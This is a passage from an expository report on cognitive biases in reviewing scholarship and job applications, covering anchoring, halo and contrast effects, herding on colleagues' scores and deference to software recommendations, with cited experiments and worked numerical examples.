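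Now suppose she forms an opinion from the first section and then misreads one in three contrary second sections as agreeing with it. The two sections now seem to agree in 72% of files instead of 58%, and she is right in only 78% of those cases. She stops reading more often and makes more mistakes when she does, while feeling as confident as before. Because she stops, she misses any evidence in the later sections that could correct those mistakes.

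Asking every candidate the same questions prevents interviewers from choosing questions to fit a hunch, but a first impression can still affect how they judge the answers. Barrick, Swider and Stewart (2010) had interviewers rate candidates after small talk, before the structured questions began. These early ratings predicted the interviewers' final evaluations and later offers. Some of that link is legitimate, because small talk shows how well a candidate speaks, and many jobs require speaking well. Swider, Barrick and Harris (2016) found that first impressions were more closely related to the scores for early answers than to those for later ones. There is no obvious reason for this influence to fade if first impressions matter only because they measure a real skill, so the fading suggests that some of the influence is bias. It also suggests that a long enough set of fixed questions can reduce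 that bias.

### One good quality colours the others

Reviewers often score several criteria separately so that one impression doesn't decide the whole result. In 1920, the psychologist Edward Thorndike reported that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence, leadership and character were too closely correlated to be believable. He called this the halo effect, in which a general impression or one striking quality affects the ratings of separate qualities. Six scores on an application may therefore provide much less information than six independent judgments would.

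Good students often write good essays and also get good references, so a correlation between the two scores doesn't prove a halo effect. To test for one, researchers need to change one quality and keep the other fixed. Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013) did this with university teaching staff, who watched a student give either a good or a poor talk and then graded an unrelated piece of written work by the same student. Identical work got higher marks after the good talk.

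*Positive-outcome bias in peer review*, a summary from the European Association of Science Editors, describes a similar test with professional reviewers. Emerson and colleagues (2010) had 210 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals each assess one of two versions of a clinical trial report, which differed only in whether the treatment had worked better or made no difference. Of the reviewers who saw the positive version, 97% recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who saw the other. Reviewers also found about half as many errors in the positive version and scored its methods higher, although the methods sections were identical.

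A journal might reasonably prefer to publish a positive finding, so the gap in recommendations isn't necessarily bias. The methods scores are harder to defend. A reviewer who was sure the treatment worked might suspect that a trial finding no difference had gone wrong somewhere, just as a good first page makes it more likely that an applicant led her project, but the reviewers were scoring the methods as described. The error counts also suggest that they searched less thoroughly once they liked the result, or that they noticed errors and excused them.

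Mahoney (1977) found something closer to confirmation bias. Seventy-five reviewers for a psychology journal received manuscripts that described the same procedure but reported different results. They rated the manuscript and its methods more harshly when the results contradicted the theory they favoured. In Emerson's experiment, by contrast, reviewers as a group favoured positive results, and this preference did not require a prior stake in the treatment.

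These experiments used manuscripts, and a scholarship application contains no result that could be reversed as easily. Boudreau also concludes that many attempts to change peer review alter what reviewers do but have little effect on their judgements, although the information reviewers find prominent does matter. Results at the top of a paper are prominent, as are an applicant's grades and the name of her school. A foundation could test whether seeing grades early affects essay scores by moving the grades to the last page for a random half of reviewers and comparing the two groups' scores.

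### A picture of the good applicant

A reviewer can also form an early impression of what good applicants are like in general and carry it from file to file. Suppose the two best applicants among her first ten have both led a student society. She starts to look for leadership in later files, treats vague claims as signs of it, and reads the rest of a file less critically once she has found it.

Her own scores will then look like evidence that she was right. Suppose that 100 of the 200 applicants have led a society, that leadership has nothing to do with merit, and that fair scores would follow a bell curve around 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5. If she unknowingly adds one point for leadership, about 25 of the leaders and 9 of the others will reach the cut-off of 8. Nearly three-quarters of the applicants who reach it will be leaders, but only because she gave them the extra point.

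Checking how the winners turn out may not correct a reviewer who believes that leaders make good scholars. Klayman and Ha discuss a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason, who told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed "increasing by 2" and tested only sets that did so, such as 6, 8, 10. Every test succeeded, because the actual rule was any increasing numbers. Similarly, if most scholars of any kind finish their degrees, a reviewer who checks only the leaders she selected will find support for her belief even if it is wrong. She also needs to check scholars who weren't leaders. Sanbonmatsu, Posavac and colleagues (1998) discuss the related advice to test several plausible explanations against each other instead of gathering support for one.

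Comparing her 25 leaders with the 9 others would be more useful. The others had to reach 8 without the extra point, so they should do better on average if her scores otherwise measure merit. With only 34 people, though, one year's results would rarely show the difference clearly.

Nobody seems to have tested this whole process on a pile of applications. Bond and colleagues showed how an opinion about one applicant affects the reading of that applicant's file, but not how an impression formed from early files affects the reading of later ones. Laboratory experiments on stereotyping come a little closer. Participants who got no feedback on their guesses, just as reviewers get none midway through a pile, stereotyped more as they went on, as if their earlier guesses had been evidence.

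A foundation could run the missing experiment by controlling the first ten files each reviewer reads. The strongest applicants in those files would be society leaders for half the reviewers and keen researchers for the other half. Everyone would then score the same remaining files in random order. The two groups could reasonably differ at first, because they would have learned different things about the pool, but the difference should soon shrink. If the first group still favoured leaders after a hundred files, its reviewers would be holding on to a first impression that was due to chance.

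## Do the first numbers a reviewer sees pull the final score?

A reviewer may have a number in mind before she finishes reading an application, such as a colleague's 5 in the margin, last year's total, a rating from a screening program, or her own rough mark after page one. If her final score stays too close to that number, she has anchored on it. Most of these numbers contain some information about the applicant, though, so ignoring them completely would also be a mistake.

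### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, describe spinning a wheel of fortune marked from 0 to 100 in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25 among people who saw a 10, and 45 among people who saw a 65. An irrelevant 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the median estimate by 20 points, or 36% of that difference. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

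People also anchor on numbers they produce themselves. In another experiment, school students had five seconds to estimate either 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or the same product written from 1 up to 8. The median answer was 2,250 for the version starting with 8 and 512 for the version starting with 1. The correct answer is 40,320. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards by too little. A reviewer does something similar if she forms a rough mark after two sections and adjusts it as she reads the rest.

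The basic anchoring effect replicates well. The Many Labs project (Klein and colleagues, 2014) repeated four anchoring questions with more than 6,000 people and found the effect in all four. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combined 2,601 results and found an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between high and low anchors. At that size, a random person who saw the high anchor gives a higher estimate than a random person who saw the low one about 72% of the time. The effect stayed large after a correction for extensive publication bias. It was smaller or absent when the anchor was a random number, or when people saw a number without comparing anything to it. The effect also varies by task. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, in *Anchoring in Economics*, reviewed 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, and note that later studies found weaker and less consistent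 effects than early ones.

So an anchor like the wheel should worry a reviewer least. The scores she sees are harder to dismiss because they are usually about the applicant and on the scale she is using.

### Why anchors work

Psychologists have three main explanations, and each suggests a different remedy. Tversky and Kahneman proposed insufficient adjustment, in which people start from the number, move away until they reach a value that seems plausible, and stop there. Suppose a reviewer would find anything from 6 to 8 reasonable for an applicant. She stops at 6 if she starts from a colleague's 4, and at 8 if she starts from a 10. On this account, more time and attention should help her.

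Mussweiler and Strack argued that comparing an applicant with a number changes what comes to mind. To decide whether an applicant deserves more or less than a 4, the reviewer looks for reasons why a 4 might be right, such as thin references, and she still has those reasons in mind when she picks her own score. This is a form of confirmation bias, so asking her for reasons against the 4 should help.

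Frederick and Mochon proposed that the first number a reviewer sees changes how she uses the rating scale, but not her opinion of the applicant. After seeing a 4, she thinks of a 7 as a high mark, so she gives a 7 to someone she would otherwise have given an 8. If so, she needs a written description of what a 7 means.

If anchoring happens because people stop adjusting too soon, hurrying them should make it worse. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of half or twice the true length. The high hints raised the average estimate by about 1,570 km. A time limit cut the median time for the task from 266 seconds to 124, but it did not make the anchoring significantly stronger, and the other three studies found no effect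 of time either. The river study was a weaker test than the drop in time suggests, because people with the time limit reported feeling hardly more hurried than the rest.

In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, the overall pattern of results fitted adjustment better than selective recall. Anchors had a stronger effect on people under cognitive load, who had another mental task to handle. More extreme anchors had more influence, less informative ones had less, and payment for accuracy made little difference. Röseler and colleagues consider selective recall already falsified by other researchers' experiments.

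Mussweiler (2001) found that an anchor still affected judgements a week later, which scale distortion does not easily explain. But his participants saw no competing anchors that week, whereas a reviewer sees dozens of scores in an afternoon. In two of Röseler's studies, anchoring mostly disappeared when people marked a position on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number. That would fit the idea that anchors affect how people use numbers, although the researchers had changed the format to allow faster answers.

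Some version of the adjustment explanation for anchoring currently has the best support, though the simple version, in which people run out of time to adjust, looks wrong. A tired reviewer who is also keeping track of other applicants is probably more influenced by the first numbers than a fresh one.

### Do experts anchor?

Northcraft and Neale (1987) had business students and estate agents tour a house and read an information pack, and varied only the asking price. The agents' valuations moved by about 41% of the difference in asking price, compared with 48% for the students. The agents generally denied that the asking price had influenced them. Some of that influence may have been reasonable, since a seller can know things about a house that a visitor can't see. But if the agents didn't notice it, they couldn't judge whether it was too large.

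Performance ratings resemble application scores more than house prices do. In *Anchoring Effects on Performance Judgments* (2008), Thorsteinson and colleagues found that people who first considered a high number rated performance higher than people who first considered a low one. Knowledge seems to help a little, since people in the metastudy who felt they knew more about a question anchored less on the number they saw. But a foundation couldn't simply recruit people who resist anchors, because tests of individual susceptibility are too unreliable, as Röseler and colleagues also mention.

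### The reviewer's own provisional score

A reviewer who tentatively gives an application a 5 halfway through may stay too close to that score even if the second half is better. Academic conferences are a natural place to look for this effect, because reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and can then revise the score. They seldom do so. At NeurIPS in 2016, for example, reviewers changed 9.8% of their scores after the replies. But scores would also rarely change if the replies were weak or the first readings were careful.

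Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, designed a randomised trial to separate these possibilities. They asked 108 computer science researchers, mostly PhD students, to each review the same invented paper during a half-hour video call. The participants believed the study was about animated figures. Half of them, the control group, saw a working animation in which the paper's method raised a rating from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other half saw the animation frozen on its first frame, where the rating reached only 2.23.

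After those reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter pretended to discover a technical fault, had them reload the page and invited them to revise. The fault was clearly not the authors' mistake, so reviewers had no reason to lower the paper's score for it. Once the animation worked, both groups had seen the same paper, so without anchoring the revised scores should match the control group's.

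| | Overall score (1–10) | Score for the paper's evidence (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Control group | 6.04 | 2.35 |
| Frozen figure, first score | 5.52 | 1.91 |
| Frozen figure, revised score | 5.91 | 2.39 |

The weak figure lowered the first scores, clearly for the evidence score (p = 0.01) and less clearly for the overall score (p = 0.06). Liu and colleagues then compared the revised scores with the control group's and found no significant difference on either measure (p = 0.61 for both). Of the 54 reviewers who saw the frozen figure, 39 kept their overall score, 9 raised it by one point and 6 by two. So a reviewer who leaves a score unchanged hasn't necessarily anchored on it.

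A null result from a trial this small leaves a lot open. The published averages and effect sizes imply that overall scores varied between reviewers with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. With 54 people in each group, the standard error of the difference between two averages is then

1.7 × √(2/54) ≈ 0.33.

The revised average was 0.13 points below the control average, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 points above it to 0.8 below. The frozen figure had lowered scores by only 0.52 to begin with, so the trial rules out very little for the overall score. The evidence score is more informative. Its first gap was 0.44, and the same calculation gives a remaining gap of at most about 0.3, so reviewers are unlikely to have kept all of their original error on that measure, but they could have kept half of it.

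The setting also made revising easy, because the new evidence was unmistakable, it arrived minutes after the first score, and nobody else could see the reviewer change her mind. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may defend a score harder when colleagues are watching. In their study, the 13 unconfident reviewers who saw the frozen figure gave an average final score of 5.62, compared with 6.15 for unconfident controls. Confident reviewers averaged 6.00 in both groups. With so few people, the gap among unconfident reviewers could easily be chance, but it would be worth testing because reviewers are often least sure about applicants near the cut-off.

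The second half of a scholarship file gives a reviewer weaker evidence than a repaired graph does, and nobody prompts her to reconsider. She can easily avoid being pulled by an early overall mark if she doesn't write one down until she has finished the file. Revisiting early scores may be worthwhile for a separate reason, since some reviewers score cautiously at the start of a pile.

### A colleague's score

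Reviewers respond to each other's scores. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment by Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019) in which reviewers scored research proposals, saw made-up scores presented as other reviewers' scores, and could then update their own. Of these reviewers, 47% changed their scores. At a 2018 computational linguistics conference, a reviewer's final score depended mostly on her first score and how far it was from the other reviewers' scores, while the authors' reply had only a marginal influence.

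Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether reviewers herd, meaning that they follow whoever speaks first, in a trial at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They varied whether a supporter or a critic of a paper opened the discussion and found no evidence that it mattered. This result is compatible with reviewers moving towards the average score, since they can do that regardless of who spoke first. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that showing reviewers each other's scores is harmless.

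Moving towards a colleague's score can even be sensible. Suppose that two reviewers make independent errors with a variance of 1. If the second reviewer moves halfway towards the first one's score, the variance of her own error falls to 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. She has improved her score by using someone else's work. But the foundation probably averages the two scores, and that average now consists of three-quarters of the first reviewer's opinion and one-quarter of the second's. If she moves a share w of the way, the variance of the average is

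(1 + w²) / 2,

which is 0.5 if she ignores the other score and 0.625 if she moves halfway. The foundation's average gets worse although her own score got better. The gap between the two scores also halves, so the reviewers appear to agree more. Studies of grant panels fit this picture, since disagreement falls sharply after discussion, but Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) concluded that discussion did not make the panels' scores more reliable. A foundation that pays for two opinions should collect both before either reviewer sees the other's.

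### A score from an earlier round

The same arithmetic applies when a second-round reviewer sees the first-round score. If she moves her own score halfway towards it and the foundation then averages the two rounds, the first-round score has three-quarters of the weight in the final score.

The first-round scores of applicants who got through are also too high on average. Tversky and Kahneman discuss this as regression toward the mean. People who do best on one test usually do a little worse on the next, because part of their first result was luck. Suppose the pool averages 6 and the scores of two independent reviewers correlate at 0.5. An applicant who got an 8 in the first round should expect 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 7 from a new reviewer. A second round helps by filtering out some of that luck, but a reviewer who has seen the 8 will tend to score closer to it, which keeps more of the luck in the result.

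The bias may run the other way for people who reapply after a rejection. In an experiment by Stelmakh and colleagues (2021), novice reviewers who learned that another conference had rejected a paper scored it almost a point lower on a ten-point scale. A past rejection is some evidence about quality, but it concerns an earlier version. A reviewer who sees it first may still give a lower score to an applicant who has since fixed the weaknesses.

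### A recommendation from software

Experiments on software recommendations give conflicting results. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 575 people online to screen résumés for 16 occupations, and 528 provided usable data. In each round, participants had four minutes to pick three of five candidates. Four were qualified and matched for quality, two of them White and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified and served as an attention check. Participants first chose without help, then with simulated AI recommendations that were balanced, moderately biased or completely biased. Picking three of the four qualified candidates meant favouring one group. The table shows how likely participants were to pick more White candidates than others.

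| Recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Balanced | 49% | 54% |
| Mostly White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Mostly other candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Only White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only other candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants followed the software's moderate bias almost exactly. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor were about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the software recommended only non-White candidates. Taking a test of unconscious racial associations beforehand shifted some choices by about 13 percentage points towards candidates who didn't fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

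The set-up made it easy for participants to follow the software. The candidates were equally good, so a recommendation could act as a tie-breaker, and people who trusted it had no reason to think they were choosing a weaker candidate. Many participants were also rushed or inattentive. They picked the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, and the researchers excluded those rounds.

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied experienced admissions officers at a selective American university. They built two similarly accurate models that predicted admission on a scale from 1 to 10, and for each of 19,545 real applications they randomly chose which model's score the officers saw. The models disagreed on 73% of applicants, by two points on average. Among those applicants, showing the higher score instead of the lower one raised the chance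 of admission by 0.42 percentage points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The interval around that estimate excludes effects much above one percentage point. Only about 4% of these applicants got in, so an extra percentage point would improve an applicant's chances by a quarter. The models also disagreed most about middling applicants, whom the university rejects almost regardless of a point or two in their score. Among applicants with a 9 or 10 from at least one model, Lee and colleagues still found no consistent effect. Their trial is much stronger evidence about professional reviewers than an online experiment, but it compared different scores with each other, not with having no score. It also can't show whether the officers ignored the scores or used them loosely enough that small differences didn't matter.

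Several differences could explain why these two studies conflict. The admissions officers had essays, letters and years of experience, and the university presented the scores as a rough guide to which files deserved attention. Wilson's online participants had short, near-identical résumés and a direct suggestion about whom to pick. For most of the pile, a scholarship reviewer's position is like that of the officers. It is more like that of Wilson's participants when she has to choose late in the day between a few applicants who all look like a 7 or an 8.

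Whether reviewers should resist this pull depends on how good the software is. *Better Together* (2025) tested reports from interviews conducted by AI, which gave recruiters information that a résumé lacks. Recruiters who saw the reports shortlisted candidates who were substantially more likely to pass a final interview with interviewers who did not know how the candidates had been selected. Overruling a useful test can also do harm. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a study of 15 service firms in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations tended to get worse hires.

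The evidence is mixed on whether reviewers can follow software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which child-welfare hotline workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was mistaken, but also an experiment in which people supervising automated decisions intervened least on the least accurate recommendations.

A foundation that wants to use such scores can test its own reviewers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends randomly assigning reviewers to work alone, with a prediction, or with a prediction and the evidence behind it, and checking whether they defer to the software more for some groups of applicants. Random assignment avoids a problem that arises at the Danish job portal in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), where recruiters decide for each job whether to consult the software, often according to how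 hard the job seems to fill. Comparing the jobs where they consulted it with the jobs where they didn't would mix the effect of the recommendations with differences between the jobs.

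## Does the candidate seen just before change the next candidate's score?

Even when reviewers don't see each other's scores, the application they just read can cause a contrast effect in how they score the next one. Researchers first looked for this effect using videotaped interviews, and later in tens of thousands of real interviews.

### Recorded performances

Many later researchers copied an experiment that Wexley and colleagues published in 1972. According to Mills (2004), in *The Contrast Effect in a Competency Based Situational Interview*, each participant watched three videotaped job interviews and rated the last candidate. The first two candidates were both strong, both average or both weak. The earlier interviews explained only 1% or 2% of the variation in ratings when the last candidate was clearly strong or clearly weak, but 80% when the last candidate was average. If equal numbers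 of people had seen the strong pair and the weak pair, a share that large would put the two groups' average ratings about four standard deviations apart.

Professionals also respond, but less dramatically. Yeates, Eva and colleagues asked 41 senior doctors in England and Wales to grade videos of first-year doctors examining patients. The people in the videos followed scripts for good, borderline or poor performances, according to UBC News' *Examiners tend to grade relative to work already seen* (2012). Each senior doctor was randomly assigned to grade either three good performances or three poor ones first. Everyone then graded the same three borderline performances on a scale from 1 to 6, where 3 meant borderline.

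| Grades for the borderline performances | After three good performances | After three poor performances |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Share graded as a fail | 55% | 24% |
| Share graded as a pass | 8% | 40% |

Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022), in *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, summarise three experiments of this kind. The typical gap in scores was about 0.6 standard deviations. In one experiment, the performances an examiner had just seen explained 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 18% for the examiner's general harshness or leniency. Examiners' written comments shifted as much as their scores, and the examiners were probably unaware of the shift.

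These experiments present examiners with an unusually strong contrast, because a real run of candidates rarely starts with three excellent or three terrible ones. Yeates and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in an actual clinical exam taken by 113 medical students at Keele University. Examiners scored some students on video in between the live ones, so different examiners saw the same video after different students. A video scored no better after weak students than after strong ones. However, the contrast was much milder than in the experiments, since the researchers classed the preceding work as strong or weak by averaging up to three previous students. Unlike the earlier examiners, those at Keele also had prompts written for each task, knew the correct diagnosis, and had practised scoring videos and compared their marks some months before. Any of these could have given them a standard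 that didn't depend on the last student.

Evidence from real job interviews was scarce for a long time. Mills collected records from 694 structured interviews for cabin crew at a British airline, including 237 pairs of consecutive candidates. Candidates were slightly less likely to get the job if the previous one had scored well, with a correlation of −0.15. The correlation between the two candidates' scores was −0.11, which could easily be chance. Because the same two assessors scored both candidates in a pair, differences in leniency between teams may have hidden some of the contrast. Avoiding this problem requires a measure of each candidate's quality that doesn't come from the same interviewer.

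### 37,000 real interviews

Radbruch and Schiprowski had such a measure in both of their data sets. The first came from a German foundation that awards study grants to first-year university students. Each interviewer meets 12 candidates over a weekend, six a day, and rates them from 1 to 10. A rating of 8 or more counts as a yes. To get a grant, a candidate needs at least two yeses and a total of at least 23 points from three ratings. There is no quota, so an interviewer can say yes to everyone. The second came from a consulting company, where interviewers typically meet three candidates in a day and rate them from 1 to 3, with a 3 being a recommendation to hire.

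Candidates were seen in a close to random order at both the foundation and the consultancy. The foundation numbered candidates and interviewers and matched them using a fixed timetable, keeping the sexes balanced. The consultancy's personnel department set the schedule and did not sort candidates by quality within each location, year and type of post. Radbruch and Schiprowski found that one candidate's quality did not predict the next one's.

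The researchers measured a candidate's quality by averaging the ratings from the candidate's other two assessors. Those assessors had seen different people beforehand, and nobody discussed candidates until the final meeting, so a contrast effect in one interview could not affect the measure. Its correlation with the interviewer's own rating was only 0.36 at the foundation and 0.25 at the consultancy. Because the measure is rough, the effects of a candidate's own quality and the previous candidate's quality both look smaller than they are. Comparing the two effects largely cancels this out, and the comparison gave similar results when the researchers measured quality in other ways.

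| | Study grants | Consulting jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Interview ratings | 29,466 | 8,423 |
| Share of yeses | 37% | 31% |
| Change in the chance of a yes if the previous candidate got one | −6 points | −13 points |
| Weight of the previous candidate's quality, relative to the candidate's own | about 25% | about 45% |
| Change in the chance of a grant or job offer for each yes given to a preceding candidate | −4 points, from an average of 25% | −6 to −7 points, from an average of 29% |

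At the foundation, about 39% of candidates got a yes when the previous candidate got a no, and about 33% when the previous candidate got a yes. This gap is roughly 30% larger than the gap between candidates with school grades above and below the median. Grades differed little among these candidates, since the foundation had already selected the top 2.5% of their school year, but it is still striking that the chance order of candidates mattered more than their grades.

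Interviewers also gave a candidate lower ratings when the other candidates they met that weekend were better, including those they met afterwards. The foundation tells interviewers to settle their ratings after the last interview, and they evidently took the full batch into account when they did. The previous candidate had about three times as much influence as the average other candidate, while the next candidate had no extra influence. If a hidden pattern in the timetable had grouped strong candidates together or kept them apart, the next candidate would have had as much influence as the previous one.

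The effect carried through to the final decisions, as the last row of the table shows, even though three different people rated each candidate, because a grant or a job offer often depended on one vote. Radbruch and Schiprowski estimated how many individual votes would have gone the other way without the dependence on the previous vote. At the foundation this was about 2% of votes for the weakest quarter of candidates and 5% for the strongest. At the consultancy it reached 10% for candidates in the better half. These figures count only votes that would have switched between no and yes, so they leave out changes such as a score falling from 10 to 9.

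### When the previous candidate matters most

The effect was largest at the start. In the second and third interviews of the weekend, a yes for the previous candidate reduced the next one's chance by about 10 points. By the last three interviews, the reduction was about 3 points. At the consultancy, it was about 15 points in the second interview of the day and 9 in the third, close to the early figure for grant interviewers. The consultancy's short runs of interviews therefore seem enough to explain its larger average, even if consultants are no more prone to contrast.

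The previous candidate's influence on the next score roughly halved when an hour or more separated the two interviews, and it nearly vanished overnight. This doesn't prove that waiting helps, because interviewers often spent the longer scheduled breaks at lunch or watching a group discussion with other candidates. Radbruch and Schiprowski separated the effect of time from that of activity by comparing the influence of the previous candidate with that of the one before, using cases in which the same 45 to 90 minutes had passed since either interview. The previous candidate still had significantly more influence. Interviewing someone else may therefore reduce the effect more than taking a break of the same length.

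The scores of interviewers who had attended three or more earlier workshops depended on the previous candidate as much as newcomers' scores did. At the consultancy, a dozen or more earlier interview days made no difference. Age, managerial responsibility and the foundation's two-day interviewer training made no difference either. So interviewers seem to become steadier over a weekend and then lose that steadiness by the next one.

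Bhargava and Fisman studied 7,684 choices by 474 speed daters, who decided after each meeting whether they wanted to see the person again. Men, though not women, were less interested in a partner if the previous one had been more attractive. The effect weakened as the evening went on, as it did with the interviewers. Unlike in the interviews, it was close to zero among people who went speed dating every week, but it was similar among everyone who went less often. People who choose to go weekly may differ from the rest in other ways, so this is weak evidence that practice removes the effect.

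Radbruch and Schiprowski counted how many of four characteristics consecutive grant candidates shared: sex, migration background, field of study and whether their parents had been to university. The more they shared, the more a yes for the first reduced the second's chance of a yes. The reduction was about 8 percentage points when the previous candidate was more similar to the current one than the candidate two places back was. It was only about 2 points when the candidate two places back was more similar.

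### A model of what the interviewer remembers

Radbruch and Schiprowski explain these patterns with a model of associative recall, adapted from work by Bordalo and colleagues. As in the earlier model of dropouts and graduates, a situation calls up memories in proportion to how much they resemble it. Here those memories set a standard for the next candidate.

First, the interviewer unconsciously recalls earlier candidates. Each has a similarity to the current interview, which shrinks with every step back in the sequence and is smaller again if the person was different. With the values that best fit the grant data,

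similarity = 0.243^(steps back − 1) × (1 if the two candidates are alike, 0.247 if not).

A similar candidate seen immediately before has a similarity of 1, and a similar candidate seen one interview before that has a similarity of 0.243. The estimated penalty for being different is imprecise, with a standard error of about 0.3.

Second, each earlier candidate's weight is their similarity divided by the sum of all the earlier candidates' similarities. The interviewer's standard is the weighted average of the earlier candidates' quality. Because the weights add up to 1, recalling one candidate more strongly means recalling the others less, which is the interference described earlier.

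Third, the interviewer compares the current candidate with this standard:

score = quality + s × (quality − standard).

The number s measures how much the difference catches the interviewer's attention. It is zero when there is no difference, rises as the difference grows, and then levels off.

Suppose the current candidate deserves a 7 and the interviewer has already seen two others, who deserved a 9 and a 5. If the stronger one came last and resembled the current candidate, and the weaker one came earlier and was different, their similarities are 1 and 0.243 × 0.247 = 0.060. The weights are 1/1.060 = 94% and 6%, so the standard is 0.94 × 9 + 0.06 × 5 = 8.8. If s = 0.3, a value invented for this example, the candidate gets 7 + 0.3 × (7 − 8.8), or about 6.5. The next table gives two other arrangements of the same two predecessors.

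| Seen last | Seen before that | Weights | Standard | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9, similar | 5, different | 94% and 6% | 8.8 | 6.5 |
| 9, different | 5, similar | 50% and 50% | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 5, similar | 9, different | 94% and 6% | 5.2 | 7.5 |

The candidate performs the same in all three rows, and an interviewer with a perfect memory would use the same standard of 7 in each. In the middle row, the effects of recency and similarity almost exactly cancel out.

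The model accounts for most of what Radbruch and Schiprowski observed. The previous candidate has the most influence because nobody has come in between. Similar candidates produce more contrast, and candidates from last year's workshop produce none. Differences in quality also have to be large enough to notice, and most of the effect in the data came from pairs of candidates who differed widely in quality. A version of the model in which interviewers remember everyone equally well fitted the data much worse. Rival explanations, such as the belief that another yes is unlikely so soon, don't easily account for the effect of similarity.

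It is harder to explain this way why the effect fades over the weekend. Radbruch and Schiprowski suggest that each new candidate adds a memory that competes with the most recent one. That fits the early decline. If all candidates are equally similar, the fitted weight of the last candidate is 100% in the second interview, 80% in the third and 77% in the fourth. After that it hardly changes and never drops below 75%, whereas the measured effect kept falling to about a third of its initial size. Interviewers probably also form a firmer idea of the batch as they go, so the last candidate changes it less.

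### Résumés that follow a white man's

Reviewing documents may differ from interviewing people. In *Lowering the Playing Field*, Kessler, Low and Shan (2022) had 72 employers who recruited at the University of Pennsylvania each rate 40 invented résumés. A computer randomly combined grades, jobs, activities and names that suggested a sex and an ethnic group. Employers rated their interest in hiring each person from 1 to 10. They had a reason to answer honestly because the researchers used the ratings to recommend ten real students to them.

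Employers rated a résumé 0.19 points lower when the previous one had a white man's name than when it had a woman's or a minority man's name (95% interval about 0.02 to 0.35). The average drop was equivalent to lowering a candidate's grade average by 0.1 points on the American 4-point scale. The penalty was about the same for all candidates, including white men. A white man's name two résumés earlier made no difference on its own. Nor did a white man's name on the following résumé, which suggests that the randomisation worked.

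In May 2022 Kessler and colleagues called the drop in ratings after a white man's résumé a contrast effect. By August they had renamed it a sequential spillover, because it didn't come from one résumé looking better than the next. Ratings fell by 0.37 points after white men with weaker résumés and did not fall after those with stronger ones. Employers did not rate white men significantly higher overall, but they did favour them by about 0.4 points when the résumé was strong. Employers recruiting for science and engineering favoured white men directly and showed no spillover, while those recruiting for other fields showed the spillover but did not favour white men directly.

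Kessler and colleagues conclude that employers unconsciously prefer white men, and that when a white man's résumé is too weak to justify a higher rating, employers indirectly help him by marking down the next candidate. The pattern fits this account, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers drew the line between weaker and stronger résumés after seeing where employers began to favour white men, so the difference between the two groups is partly a result of where they drew it. Marking down one of a white man's 39 rivals also does little to help him. In a shuffled pile, white men are as likely as anyone else to come after a white man, so the penalty mostly adds noise to the ratings, though it could decide which of two neighbouring candidates is rated higher.

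The experiment also provides a test of ordinary contrast, because the computer randomised the previous applicant's grades and jobs too. Neither affected the next rating. Each extra grade point raised an applicant's own rating by 2.2 points, while an extra grade point for the previous applicant changed it by 0.01, with a standard error of 0.12. This rules out an effect much larger than a tenth of the effect of the applicant's own grades. In the interviews, the previous candidate's quality had 25% or 45% as much weight as the candidate's own.

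The two results are easier to reconcile if the contrast effect fades over a long sequence. By the twelfth interview of a foundation weekend, it had fallen to about half its average, and most of the 40 résumés came later in their sequence than that. Employers also know the grade scale, so they have less need to compare a 3.8 with the last applicant's grades to judge whether it is good. For someone reviewing 200 written applications, the quality of the previous file therefore probably matters less than the interview figures suggest, except among the first few files. The comparison rests on one experiment with 72 employers, and nobody seems to have tested a pile of 200.

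### When scores move towards the neighbour

A candidate's score can also move towards the level of a neighbouring candidate, an effect called assimilation. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review of research on clinical exams, describes examiners who give too much weight to features that several students have shown, so a student who follows a good performance gets a higher grade than they deserve. According to Radbruch and Schiprowski, Jin and colleagues found that doctors' consecutive decisions resemble each other.

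The original model by Bordalo and colleagues allows for both directions. In that version the interviewer starts from the standard and moves towards the candidate:

score = standard + s × (quality − standard).

If s is below 1, the score falls between the standard and the candidate's true quality, which is assimilation. If s is above 1, the interviewer overshoots the true quality, which is contrast. Since s grows with the difference, the model predicts assimilation between near-equals and contrast between candidates who are far apart. For example, a candidate who deserves a 7 gets 7.1 when the standard is 7.2 and s = 0.5, but about 6.5 when the standard is 8.8 and s = 1.3.

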